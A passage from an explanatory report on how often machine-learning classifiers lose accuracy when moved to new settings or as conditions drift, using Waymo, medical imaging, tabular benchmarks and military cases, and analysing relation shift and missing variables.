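| | Ordinary roads | Closed lanes | All driving |
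|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.7 | 5 | 3.70 |
| Driverless injury crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 50 | 0.55 |

The driverless cars have 85% fewer injury crashes overall. But if closed lanes made up a tenth of all miles, they would have 5.45 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.83 for human drivers. Waymo's published figures also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected.

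Shared software also makes failures cluster. If 100 human drivers approach a confusing set of cones and each has a 1% chance of misreading it, about one will enter the closed lane. If a fleet's software instead always misreads the layout at one site in every hundred, every car will enter the closed lane there and none will at the other 99 sites. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases, but the workers at that one site face a series of cars. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. Earlier, two Waymo cars in Phoenix mispredicted the movement of a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, and hit it within minutes of each other, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024).

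### What fleet data can fix

The shared software also makes faults easier to find and repair. If a mistake happens once in ten million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to make it. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would make it every two and a half weeks, and its sensors would record what happened. Engineers can then reproduce the situation in simulation, change the software and update every car, which spreads the lesson faster than human drivers can. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incidents in May, began updating its cars four weeks later and had finished by 29 June.

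But the first repair may cover only the versions of a problem that the fleet has already encountered. Closed lanes are one example, and school buses may be another. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses, and that it knew of 12 related police citations. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after it. That count alone doesn't show that the update was useless, since the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). To judge the school-bus repair, NHTSA would need to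 know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it.

Showing that a repair works also takes many encounters. If the repaired cars pass 300 independent closures without entering one, their true failure rate could still be about 1%, because cars with that rate would enter none of the 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A large fleet collects 300 encounters quickly, but 300 encounters with the same closure provide far less evidence than encounters at 300 different sites. Even a clean record at 300 sites is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a layout that none of those sites had.

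## How often accuracy falls when a classifier is moved

The problems with Waymo in closed lanes, Epic's sepsis alerts and Maven in the jungle became known because something went wrong or because somebody looked for problems. Such cases show how a classifier can fail in a new setting, but not how often. To estimate the rate, researchers need many classifiers, each scored both in its training setting and elsewhere.

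### Two counts from radiology

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) found 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that externally validated neural networks for diagnosing disease from medical images. The studies covered 86 algorithms, of which 70 (81%) did at least slightly worse on the external data. The trade site AuntMinnie gives the full spread of results in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

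| Change on outside data, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Algorithms (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Of the 40 algorithms that changed little, 28 fell slightly and the other 12 held steady or improved.

A second review from the same year, RAISE (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*), seems more reassuring. It examined 535 deep-learning studies published between 2015 and 2019, and could compare internal and external performance in 77 of them. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies (78%) reported a fall of 10% or less.

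The two reviews have mostly consistent results, though one reports how many losses were small and the other how many were large. If 60 of 77 studies lost 10% or less, at most 17 (22%) lost more, which is close to the 24% of algorithms that lost 0.10 or more in the review by Yu and colleagues. An average loss of 6% is also compatible with some very large losses. For example, if the 60 studies lost 3% on average and the other 17 lost 17%, the overall average would be about 6%.

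The match is only rough, because RAISE isn't limited to classifiers (the most common task in its 535 studies was outlining organs or tumours in an image) and a loss of 10% is not quite the same as a loss of 0.10. The two reviews also cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

Neither review shows how to predict which models will lose accuracy. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the fall.

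### Newer medical reviews

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still find few external tests. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies of CT and MRI scans published from 2022 onwards that met their criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03. They describe performance as consistently lower on outside data, although specificity (the share of healthy people a program correctly clears) rose in two of the six.

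In another of the six studies, the specificity of a program that detects neck fractures fell from 94% in its original test to 70% in a group of older trauma patients. Among 100 people without a fracture, it would therefore raise 30 false alarms instead of 6. The share of fractures it found rose from 85% to 86%, so a review that measured only that share would have recorded a slight improvement.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a similar gap by comparing separate groups of studies. The pooled AUC was 0.93 in 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 in 8 studies with external tests. Because the two groups tested different models, the gap of 0.03 doesn't measure how much any one model's AUC fell.

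Averages like these are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform at the next hospital. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 studies in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, only nine of which had external validation. The models detected 91% of cases on average, but the prediction interval, the range in which the true figure for a similar new study should fall 95% of the time, ran from 56% to 99%.

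The most detailed recent comparison covers studies of Parkinson's disease. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies published since 2020, most of them attempts to distinguish people with the disease from people without it. Median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies tested their models on independent data, and only 10 of those reported directly comparable figures. Performance fell in eight of the 10 and rose in two.

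| Data the model used | Score in training setting | Score on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 96.4% accuracy | 98.2% |
| Brain scans | 96% accuracy | 67% |
| Brain waves (EEG) | 99.7% accuracy | 99.9% |
| Brain waves (EEG) | 99.4% accuracy | 95.3% |
| Brain waves (EEG) | 92.5% accuracy | 90.2% |
| Several kinds combined | 97.5% accuracy | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| Handwriting | about 82% balanced accuracy | 38–65% |
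| Voice | AUC 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Voice | AUC 0.89 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Spinal fluid | AUC 0.83 | 0.72 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on sick people and its accuracy on healthy people. Guessing scores 50%, and the handwriting model scored below that at its worst. In that study, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on samples in some languages and tested it on another.

The table has only two voice models and one handwriting model, too few to show that these types lose more accuracy in new settings than brain-wave models do. The largest fall in plain accuracy, 29 points (from 96% to 67%), was in a model that used brain scans, not voice or handwriting. Its outside test had just 40 scans, so chance could move the 67% by about 15 points either way, which is still far too little to explain the fall.

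### Benchmarks outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have built benchmarks from natural shifts, which are differences that arose in the world rather than in a simulation. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set.

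WILDS, a collection of datasets published in 2021, includes pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras. An ordinary neural network's score for identifying the species fell from 47 to 31 out of 100 when it was tested on pictures from cameras in new places. The score gives each species equal weight. The accuracy of a network that looked for tumours in tissue slides fell from 93% to 70% on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training slides.

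Models trained on much broader data soon narrowed the ImageNet gap. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, matched an older network's 76% accuracy on the original test. CLIP's accuracy fell 6 points on the remade test, compared with 12 for the older network. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a large pretrained model classifies everyday photographs today.

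Broad pretraining has not removed the problem in medicine, though. One of the two voice models in the Parkinson's table builds on foundation models, and its AUC still fell from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. Pinto Neto and Pinho think such pretraining may help models generalise, but they base this on a single externally tested example. Another reason for caution is that chest X-ray models released up to 2026 still grouped images by the collection they came from.

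For data in tables, the main figures come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Its makers tuned decision-tree models on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and tested them on a group of people or institutions absent from the training data. Accuracy fell on every task, by between 1.25 and 34.5 points, with a median of 5.1. Four tasks lost more than ten points:

- whether a pupil at a new school answers the next question correctly (34.5)
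- whether a borrower in a different risk group repays a home-equity loan (22.6)
- whether people with a different disability status have public health insurance (14.5)
- whether a different type of college has a low completion rate (11.2)

The researchers accepted only datasets with a statistically significant gap, so the fall on every task doesn't show how often accuracy falls. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. The smallest, 1.25 points, was for predicting income in a different region of the United States, whereas the Californian income classifier lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. The two tasks are nearly the same, so how much accuracy a classifier loses depends on where it is moved as well as what it predicts.

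TableShift also reports that the losses closely followed changes in the base rate, the share of positive cases. A model's accuracy in its original setting and the change in base rate together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy in new settings. This doesn't establish that changed base rates caused the losses, since a new group of people usually differs in other ways. Training methods designed to cope with label shift did not eliminate the losses.

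### Models that age in one place

A classifier can also lose accuracy without being moved, because the setting changes around it. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets and found that quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. This is the figure people quote most often for this kind of decline.

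For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from some time later. They then divided the model's later error by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means that the average squared error has doubled.

The 91% is limited evidence about classifiers because the models predicted quantities, such as the length of a flight delay or the next day's share price, rather than categories. Most of the results also come from two industries, since fifteen of the datasets covered airports and eleven covered company shares. Vela and colleagues don't say how large an increase in error had to be to count as a decline, so the 91% may include small ones. Some of their models kept nearly the same error for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of good performance, but a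 linear model trained on the same records stayed accurate.

They deliberately chose data without abrupt changes, and concluded that drift in the data can't fully explain why models become less accurate as they age. That conclusion holds only for drift that a person would notice on a chart. An unaltered model's average error can rise only through input shift or relation shift, so something in the data must have changed even where the chart looked smooth.

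Evidence about deployed medical systems is scarcer but more directly relevant. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The table also gives the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that the model's high predictions are too high and its low predictions too low.

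| System | AUC before deployment | AUC after six months | Slope before deployment | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems lost some AUC, though the outpatient system's loss was within the margin of error. In the first six months, the AUC of the ward and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes were already below 0.9. They still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their predicted percentages would have misled staff who relied on them. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics.

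Longer studies have found declines too. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia in surgical patients between 2014 and 2023. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three. The researchers recalibrated the models between two and six times, which restored both measures in the readmission model but only steadied calibration in the other two. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, a combined performance score fell over time for every model, but the model that ranked first at the start still ranked first at the end.

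A deliberate change in how an organisation works can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than years of gradual drift. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Between the earliest and last periods in the data, the call centre changed its staffing and reorganised its agents' skills. Models trained on the earliest period with only basic inputs had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 in the last period, which is worse than guessing. Adding data about the centre's operations raised the AUC to 0.715 for one type of model and 0.549 for another. Models trained after the reorganisation had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 in the last period.

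A classifier does not necessarily get worse over a given period. The retrained sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, for example, had not done so after 15 months. It is also unclear how many hospitals would notice a decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of published frameworks for introducing medical AI, which found that 84% of the frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

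### Why the counts may be too high or too low

The share of models that undergo an external test is uncertain. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* puts it at 1.4%, or 83 of the 6,018 papers in the review by Yu and colleagues. In RAISE it was 31%, or 169 of 535. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because a search that returns thousands of papers picks up many that don't present a diagnostic algorithm. By either figure, most models have not been tested externally, so nobody knows how they would have performed.

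Poor results may also go unpublished. Kelly and colleagues suspect this because so many of the published models performed well both inside and outside their own hospitals. If researchers published a fall of 0.10 or more only half as often as any other result, the 24% in the published record would correspond to about 39% of all models tested.

Other biases make falls in accuracy look more common or larger than shift alone would. A model's original score is often too high, so it would drop in any fair test, even at the same hospital. One cause is leakage between training and test data. A brain scan consists of many slices, and if slices from one patient end up in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a demonstration in which this mistake inflated accuracy by about 26 points. When the researchers kept each patient's slices together, accuracy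 was about 67%.

Reporting the best of many attempts has a similar effect. If a team tests 20 models on 100 patients, and each model is truly 85% accurate and makes mistakes independently of the others, the best will typically score 91% or 92% by luck. If the team publishes that score and another hospital then measures 85%, the model's accuracy appears to have fallen by six or seven points, although nothing about the patients has changed.

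Small outside samples make measured accuracy noisy. The outside datasets in the review by Yu and colleagues were significantly smaller than the ones used for development. With 50 patients who have a disease and 50 who don't, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.85 will score below 0.80 about one time in ten by chance, so a single fall of a few hundredths is weak evidence about any one model. But noise would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why 70 of the 86 algorithms did worse on outside data.

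In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University on mammograms from Emory University and from the software company iCAD. The model first classifies the edge of a lump, then uses the result to predict whether the lump is cancerous. Its AUC for edges fell clearly, from 0.95 on 78 images at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on iCAD's images, with margins of error that do not come close to overlapping. For cancer, AUC fell by an average of 0.12 across this model and two others, but this fall is doubtful because the margins of error overlapped at all three sites.

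The labels may explain part of that difference. A single radiologist judged the edges in the Duke training images, and other radiologists may classify the same edges differently. Biopsies determined which lumps were cancerous, and their results depend much less on who reads them. A score can therefore fall because a second site labels its images differently, even if the model works as well as before.

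Yu and colleagues advise caution even when a model does better on outside data, since leakage or an unrepresentative sample can also produce that result.

Benchmark makers look for shifts that reduce accuracy, so benchmarks have the opposite problem from published medical studies. These hard cases are useful for comparing methods, but the share of tasks on which accuracy falls can't be taken as a general failure rate. None of these counts separates input shift from relation shift.

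### What to expect from a move

A medical image classifier will probably score lower when tested at another institution, as about four in five have done in published studies. The typical loss is around 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about one model in four loses 0.10 or more. That last figure is based on only 86 algorithms, so the true share could be anywhere from one in six to one in three because of sampling error alone, and it could be higher if failures went unpublished.

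Whether to correct for inflated original scores depends on the question. A scientist measuring how much accuracy falls because of a change of setting should subtract the inflation, which makes the estimated loss smaller. A hospital deciding whether to trust an advertised score should leave the inflation in, because it will see the whole drop from that score, whatever the cause.

Other fields have no comparable rate. TableShift's median loss of 5.1 points is in the same range, but its tasks were chosen because accuracy fell on them. For models that stay in one place, the medical studies suggest that performance declines gradually over months or years, with much larger losses possible after a reorganisation. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the gradual decline was 0.02 to 0.07 in AUC.

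A hospital that buys an image classifier with an advertised AUC of 0.90 should therefore plan for about 0.85 and not be surprised by 0.80.

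## How often a missing variable is the cause

Counts of how often accuracy falls do not show why it falls. To learn how often a missing variable is the cause, researchers would have to measure how much of each fall comes from relation shift, and then show that a missing variable produced that shift. They have begun to measure relation shift in tabular data, but attributing it to missing variables is still mostly conjecture.

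### Relation shift in moves between places

Liu and colleagues, who also ran the Puerto Rico experiment, moved classifiers between US states, cities and years, and split each fall in performance into input shift and relation shift. Their conference paper reports that performance fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of settings. Relation shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of those pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%.

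These numbers do not fit together. The paper's introduction and Namkoong's slides both give 80% instead of 87.2%. The paper also describes 169 as the number of all possible pairs in its main settings. That matches the total from three survey tasks with 50 destinations each, the road-accident task with 13, and the taxi task and a comparison across years with three each. But one of those pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points, so the 169 cannot all have lost more than 8. The 87.2% cannot be a share of 169 either, because 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. If both percentages are shares of the same total, that total is probably 47, 94 or 141.

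In the abstract of their August 2025 revision, Wang and colleagues report 172 pairs from eight datasets and call relation shifts the "most prevalent" type, but give no percentage.

The general result, that relation shift dominates most of the large falls in this benchmark, doesn't depend on the discrepancy, but the exact share is less certain. By the paper's figures, 17% of the pairs lie between the 50% and 60% marks, so a different definition of the shared population could move some of them across the line. The pairs also overlap heavily, because 163 of the 169 possible moves start from three states (California, Mississippi and Nebraska). A peculiarity in one state's records could therefore affect 50 or more results.

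The figure of 80% or 87% also depends on which moves were tested, and most were between American states. Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the largest demographic group in five common datasets and tested them on the smallest, for example moving from white men to non-white women. These classifiers did almost as well as the best ones trained on the smaller group, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes had hardly changed. The software page for *WhyShift*, the benchmark from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, lists input shift as the dominant type in three of its four road-accident settings and in both of its comparisons across years.

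### Accuracy at home as a guide to accuracy elsewhere

Liu and colleagues also used their 22 training methods to check how well a model's accuracy in the training setting predicts its accuracy in the new one, for seven moves between settings. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy in the new setting that is accounted for by a straight-line fit to accuracy in the training setting.

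| Prediction and move | Points lost | Due to relation shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
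| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy in the original setting predicts accuracy in the new one well for the two moves with little relation shift, but poorly for most of the others. When only the mix of inputs changes, the same rule is correct in both settings, so a model that has learned it better usually does better in both. Under relation shift, learning the old rule more exactly can make a model less accurate in the new setting.

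In the invented patrol footage, a man with a rifle is a threat in about 76% of sightings in training and 12.5% in deployment. Suppose one classifier detects 60% of the rifles and a second detects 95%, and each flags every man whose rifle it detects. On these sightings, the second classifier is right 74% of the time in training, compared with 55% for the first. In deployment, the second is right only 16% of the time, compared with 43% for the first. A developer who chose between them by test score would therefore have used the less accurate classifier in the new district.

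Research on images had suggested a much more regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar test images against its accuracy on images from a different source. For most of the shifts they tested, the points lay close to a straight line on rescaled axes. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on the remade ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. The models still lost accuracy on the new images, but those that did best on the familiar images also did best on the new ones.

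The same paper reports exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, and artificially varying the training images only reduced it. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, which is an input shift, so a weak link between accuracy in the old and new settings does not prove relation shift. The tabular results also show this, because the taxi move has the most relation shift but a higher R² than the accident move.

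Later work has found more ways for the pattern to fail. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that ordinary vision models and models trained on images with text fall on two separate lines when accuracy in new settings is plotted against accuracy in the original setting. Original accuracy is therefore no guide to which kind of model will do better elsewhere. The severity of a model's mistakes in the original setting, measured by the distance between the wrong and right categories in a tree of categories, better predicted performance elsewhere across both kinds. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled examples combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the pattern, so that models that do better in the original setting do worse elsewhere.

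Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight line is often an artefact of pooling different kinds of examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team trained thousands of models and looked for groups of examples in the second setting that the best models from the first setting got wrong, excluding examples that were simply hard to classify. Some of these groups have a recognisable theme. The groups are good evidence that a high overall correlation can hide failures, but they don't show how often a classifier in use will meet such failures, because the team searched for them.

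These exceptions also weaken a way to estimate accuracy without labels. When accuracies fall on a line, the rate at which two neural networks agree tends to fall on one too, and measuring agreement doesn't require labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the training data contain a misleading correlation, both relations bend into a moon shape, with agreement above accuracy. Two networks that learned the same misleading cue can give the same wrong answer, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

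### From relation shift to a missing variable

Liu and colleagues "conjecture" that relation shifts are common in tabular data because of missing features, such as economic and political conditions that differ between places. Checking this for a given move requires naming the missing variable, adding it and refitting the model. They tested one variable, English proficiency, on two moves. Adding it removed most of the loss in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota. Two tests are far too few to estimate how often a missing variable is the cause, and English proficiency may itself be a proxy for another variable in Puerto Rico.

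Relation shift can have causes other than a missing variable. The label may be defined differently between settings, or contain more errors in one of them. If 30% of people with a given record have a disease, but doctors at one hospital miss a third of the cases, that hospital's data will show 20%. The relation appears to have shifted by ten percentage points, although the patients are the same. People's behaviour may also have changed, so the same circumstances now lead to a different outcome.

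| Suspected source of the relation shift | Test |
|---|---|
| Missing variable | Add the variable, refit on the old setting, and test in the new one |
| Changed definition | Label cases from both settings again under one definition |
| Labelling error | Have a second person or a laboratory test check a sample of labels |
| Changed behaviour | Rule out the others, then compare the same kinds of people before and after |

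The last test is the weakest because nobody can rule out every unrecorded variable. A change in behaviour may have a hidden cause, such as a new tax or a rumour, and whether that cause counts as a missing variable depends partly on how one defines the term.

The move from Nebraska to Louisiana shows that the categories can be hard to separate. The model predicts whether someone on a low income has public health insurance, and according to Namkoong's slides, income is the input whose relation to the outcome changed most. A likely reason is Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. Louisiana extended it to more adults in 2016 and Nebraska did so only in 2020, and the benchmark's sample code loads survey records from 2018. If the records in this test are from the same year, a person in Louisiana could have public insurance while someone with the same income in Nebraska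 did not.

The eligibility rule is a missing variable in the sense that it affects the outcome and isn't in the table, but it is also a changed rule. Adding a column for it would not have helped a model trained only in Nebraska, because every record there would have had the same value. Liu and colleagues did not measure the share of failures due to missing variables, which would be high if it included such cases and lower if it included only failures that one more column could have fixed.

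A drop in accuracy may not have a single cause. Suppose a classifier loses ten points in a new hospital where the staff use both a different treatment and a different definition of the disease. Correcting the treatment data alone recovers two points, correcting the definition alone recovers two, and correcting both recovers all ten. The remaining six points are recovered only when both are corrected, so dividing them between the two causes requires a convention, and the choice of convention determines which cause counts as the main one.

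*TabFSBench* (2025) tests what happens when columns that a model had in training become unavailable later, as when a sensor breaks. A variable that nobody ever recorded is a different problem, because there is no blank column to show a hospital that it is missing.

### Tests for hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues tried to detect missing variables without identifying which ones were missing. They looked for hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. Because such confounding can cause every kind of shift at once, they measured each kind in eight datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, on subjects such as hospital readmission, diabetes, food stamps and unemployment.

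They measured shift using mutual information, which here is how much knowing the setting reduces uncertainty about the inputs or the label. They took ten random samples of 40,000 records from each dataset. Every kind of shift was significantly above zero in all eight datasets, and they concluded that hidden confounding was present.

The numbers for relation shift can't be right as printed. In seven of the eight datasets they lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit of information, so nothing can reveal more than that about it. They also break an identity that the four measures must satisfy:

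(setting and inputs) + (setting and label, given the inputs) = (setting and label) + (setting and inputs, given the label)

For hospital readmission, the left side is 0.097 + 2.032 = 2.129 and the right side is 0.068 + 0.107 = 0.175. If the other three measurements are correct, the relation shift should be 0.175 − 0.097 = 0.078. The same calculation for the other datasets gives values from about 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. All of these values are above zero, so the claim that every kind of shift occurs may still hold, although the smallest values could easily be estimation error.

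Even if the numbers were correct, they would not establish hidden confounding, because other changes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a second hospital has older patients and, for unrelated reasons, uses newer criteria for sepsis. The inputs, the base rate of sepsis and the relation between the inputs and the diagnosis would all differ from those at the first hospital, without any hidden common cause.

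The researchers also had the language model GPT-4o list possible hidden causes for several datasets. For the food stamp dataset, one suggestion was each state's economic policy, which could affect both household income and eligibility. Such a list is a good starting point for collecting data, but it is not evidence that any item on it caused a fall in accuracy.

### Inputs that occur in only one setting

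A more basic difficulty with counting relation shifts is that the usual definition fails when some inputs occur in only one of the two settings, as Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If nobody over 60 appears in the training setting, the training data do not define a label rate for 70-year-olds there, so any rate could be assigned to them. An average that includes them can therefore take arbitrary values, however much data is collected.

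Liu and colleagues' splitting method avoids this by comparing only inputs that both settings share. But it then counts the loss on all other inputs as input shift, whether or not the relation would also have changed for them. The 100% figure for the taxi move should be read with some caution for a similar reason. The model's inputs describe location and time, and the more precisely they describe location, the fewer New York trips have a counterpart in Bogotá.

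Chen and Xia propose a replacement that is always defined. It pairs inputs from one setting with nearby inputs from the other, keeping the total distance small, and then compares the labels within each pair. This gives a usable bound on a model's error in the new setting, which was their aim, but it is less suited to finding causes. If the training setting has only 30-year-olds and the new one only 60-year-olds, the method has to pair 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds. The two groups' disease rates will differ even if age affects risk in the same way in both settings, and the measure will count that difference as relation shift.

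### Why pictures differ from tables, and intent from identity

Liu and colleagues expect relation shifts to be rarer in image recognition. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains the information they needed to choose the label, and a new background, such as snow around a tank, doesn't change that label. By contrast, the other columns of a table don't fully determine the label "earned more than $50,000", so two people with identical records can have different labels. Liu and colleagues make an exception for image data with many labelling errors. Images labelled from another source are also an exception, such as chest X-rays labelled by a laboratory test for COVID-19.

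Hostile intent is more like income than like the identity of a tank. Applying the formula for a missing variable with two contexts to the patrol example illustrates the difference. In that example, the share of sightings from districts where civilians carry rifles rises from 5% to 90%.

| Label | Rate where civilians don't carry rifles | Rate where they do | Change after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
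| "This is a rifle" | 98% | 97% | under 1 point |
| "This man is a threat" | 80% | 5% | about 64 points |

Both classifiers receive the same images and are moved to the same new setting. Local custom matters greatly for predicting what an armed man means to do and hardly at all for detecting his rifle, because the images are enough to identify the rifle but not his intent. Some footage does show intent, for instance if the man is firing at the patrol. But much of what an army would like to predict happens before that point, when a threatening act and an innocent one can look alike.

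This argument about how labels arise uses invented numbers, not a measured rate. To measure the rate, researchers would need footage from two countries with labels that record what people were actually doing. If annotators judged intent from the video alone, the label would mean "looks hostile to an annotator", and the video would again contain enough information to predict it. A classifier could then score well in the second country even if most of the people it flagged were harmless, because the annotators had misread the same scenes. A dataset built this way would show little relation shift even if there was a lot.

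### Incident records and military systems

Incident databases collect failures from actual use, but they don't offer an easy way to count how often a missing variable is the cause. The best-known public one, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. Its coders can usually tell from those reports what a system was for and whom it harmed, but they often have to infer the technical cause. One coding scheme for the database has separate fields for known and potential technical failures.

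Waymo's recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes shows how hard it is to classify an incident's cause from a report. Someone classifying the May incidents from the company's report alone could reasonably choose wrong priority, failed recognition or both. Missing variables are especially easy to overlook, because a fact that nobody recorded is unlikely to appear in a news report. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would not appear in the news at all, since the hospitals never used it and it harmed nobody.

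Even if every incident in the database were coded correctly, the counts would not give a failure rate. If 40 of 200 incidents involved a missing variable, the rate could be 40 in a thousand deployments or 40 in a million, because the database doesn't count the deployments that went well. The 20% would also be an unreliable estimate of the share of all failures that involve a missing variable, because journalists are more likely to report a car that drives into roadworks than a loan model that has become slightly worse in one region.

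The published figures for military classifiers don't show how often a missing variable is the cause either. Maven's success rates in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, and the 25% figure from the Air Force's missile test, show that performance was poor or fell in new conditions, but they don't separate input shift from relation shift. They also concern object recognition, where a missing variable is less likely to be the cause than it would be for a program that judged intent.

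## What the cases share and which safeguards would have caught them

Nobody yet knows how often a missing variable causes these failures, but the individual cases are easier to compare. For each case, the table below lists answers to the same three questions and shows how strong the evidence is that a learned classifier caused the failure.

| Case | Did the inputs change? | Did their meaning change? | Would one more recorded variable have helped? | Evidence against a learned classifier |
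|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | Somewhat | Yes, for 89% of the loss | Yes, English proficiency | Strong |
| Air Force missile test | Yes | Unknown | Probably not; it needed overhead images | Moderate: one official's account |
| Maven in jungle and snow | Yes | Unknown | Probably not | Moderate: test scores without methods |
| Kabul strike | No known classifier | Yes, for human observers | Probably, how common the signs were | None |
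| Minab strike | The building changed, its record did not | No sign of it | No; an analyst had recorded the change elsewhere | Not established |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Yes | Yes, for signs of the hospital | No; it needed balanced disease rates | Strong |
| Pneumonia and asthma | No | It would have, once the model decided treatment | Yes, treatment and the reasons for it | Strong for the rule, but no hospital used it |
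| Sepsis alert in spring 2020 | Yes | Plausible, not measured | Not before there were labelled COVID-19 cases | Strong for poor warnings, weak for shift as the reason |
| Tempe crash | No sign of it | No sign of it | No; the software discarded positions it had | Partial: wrong labels, but also design and an inattentive driver |
| Waymo at dark traffic lights | Yes | Possibly | Yes, news of the wider power cut | Weak: remote support was the main cause |
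| Waymo in closed lanes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: Waymo cited failed recognition in some incidents |

Puerto Rico is the only case in which researchers named a missing variable, added it and recovered most of the lost performance. Doctors also named a missing variable in the asthma case, but nobody could test their explanation. The Minab and Tempe cases have little to do with distribution shift.

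### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs with a new meaning

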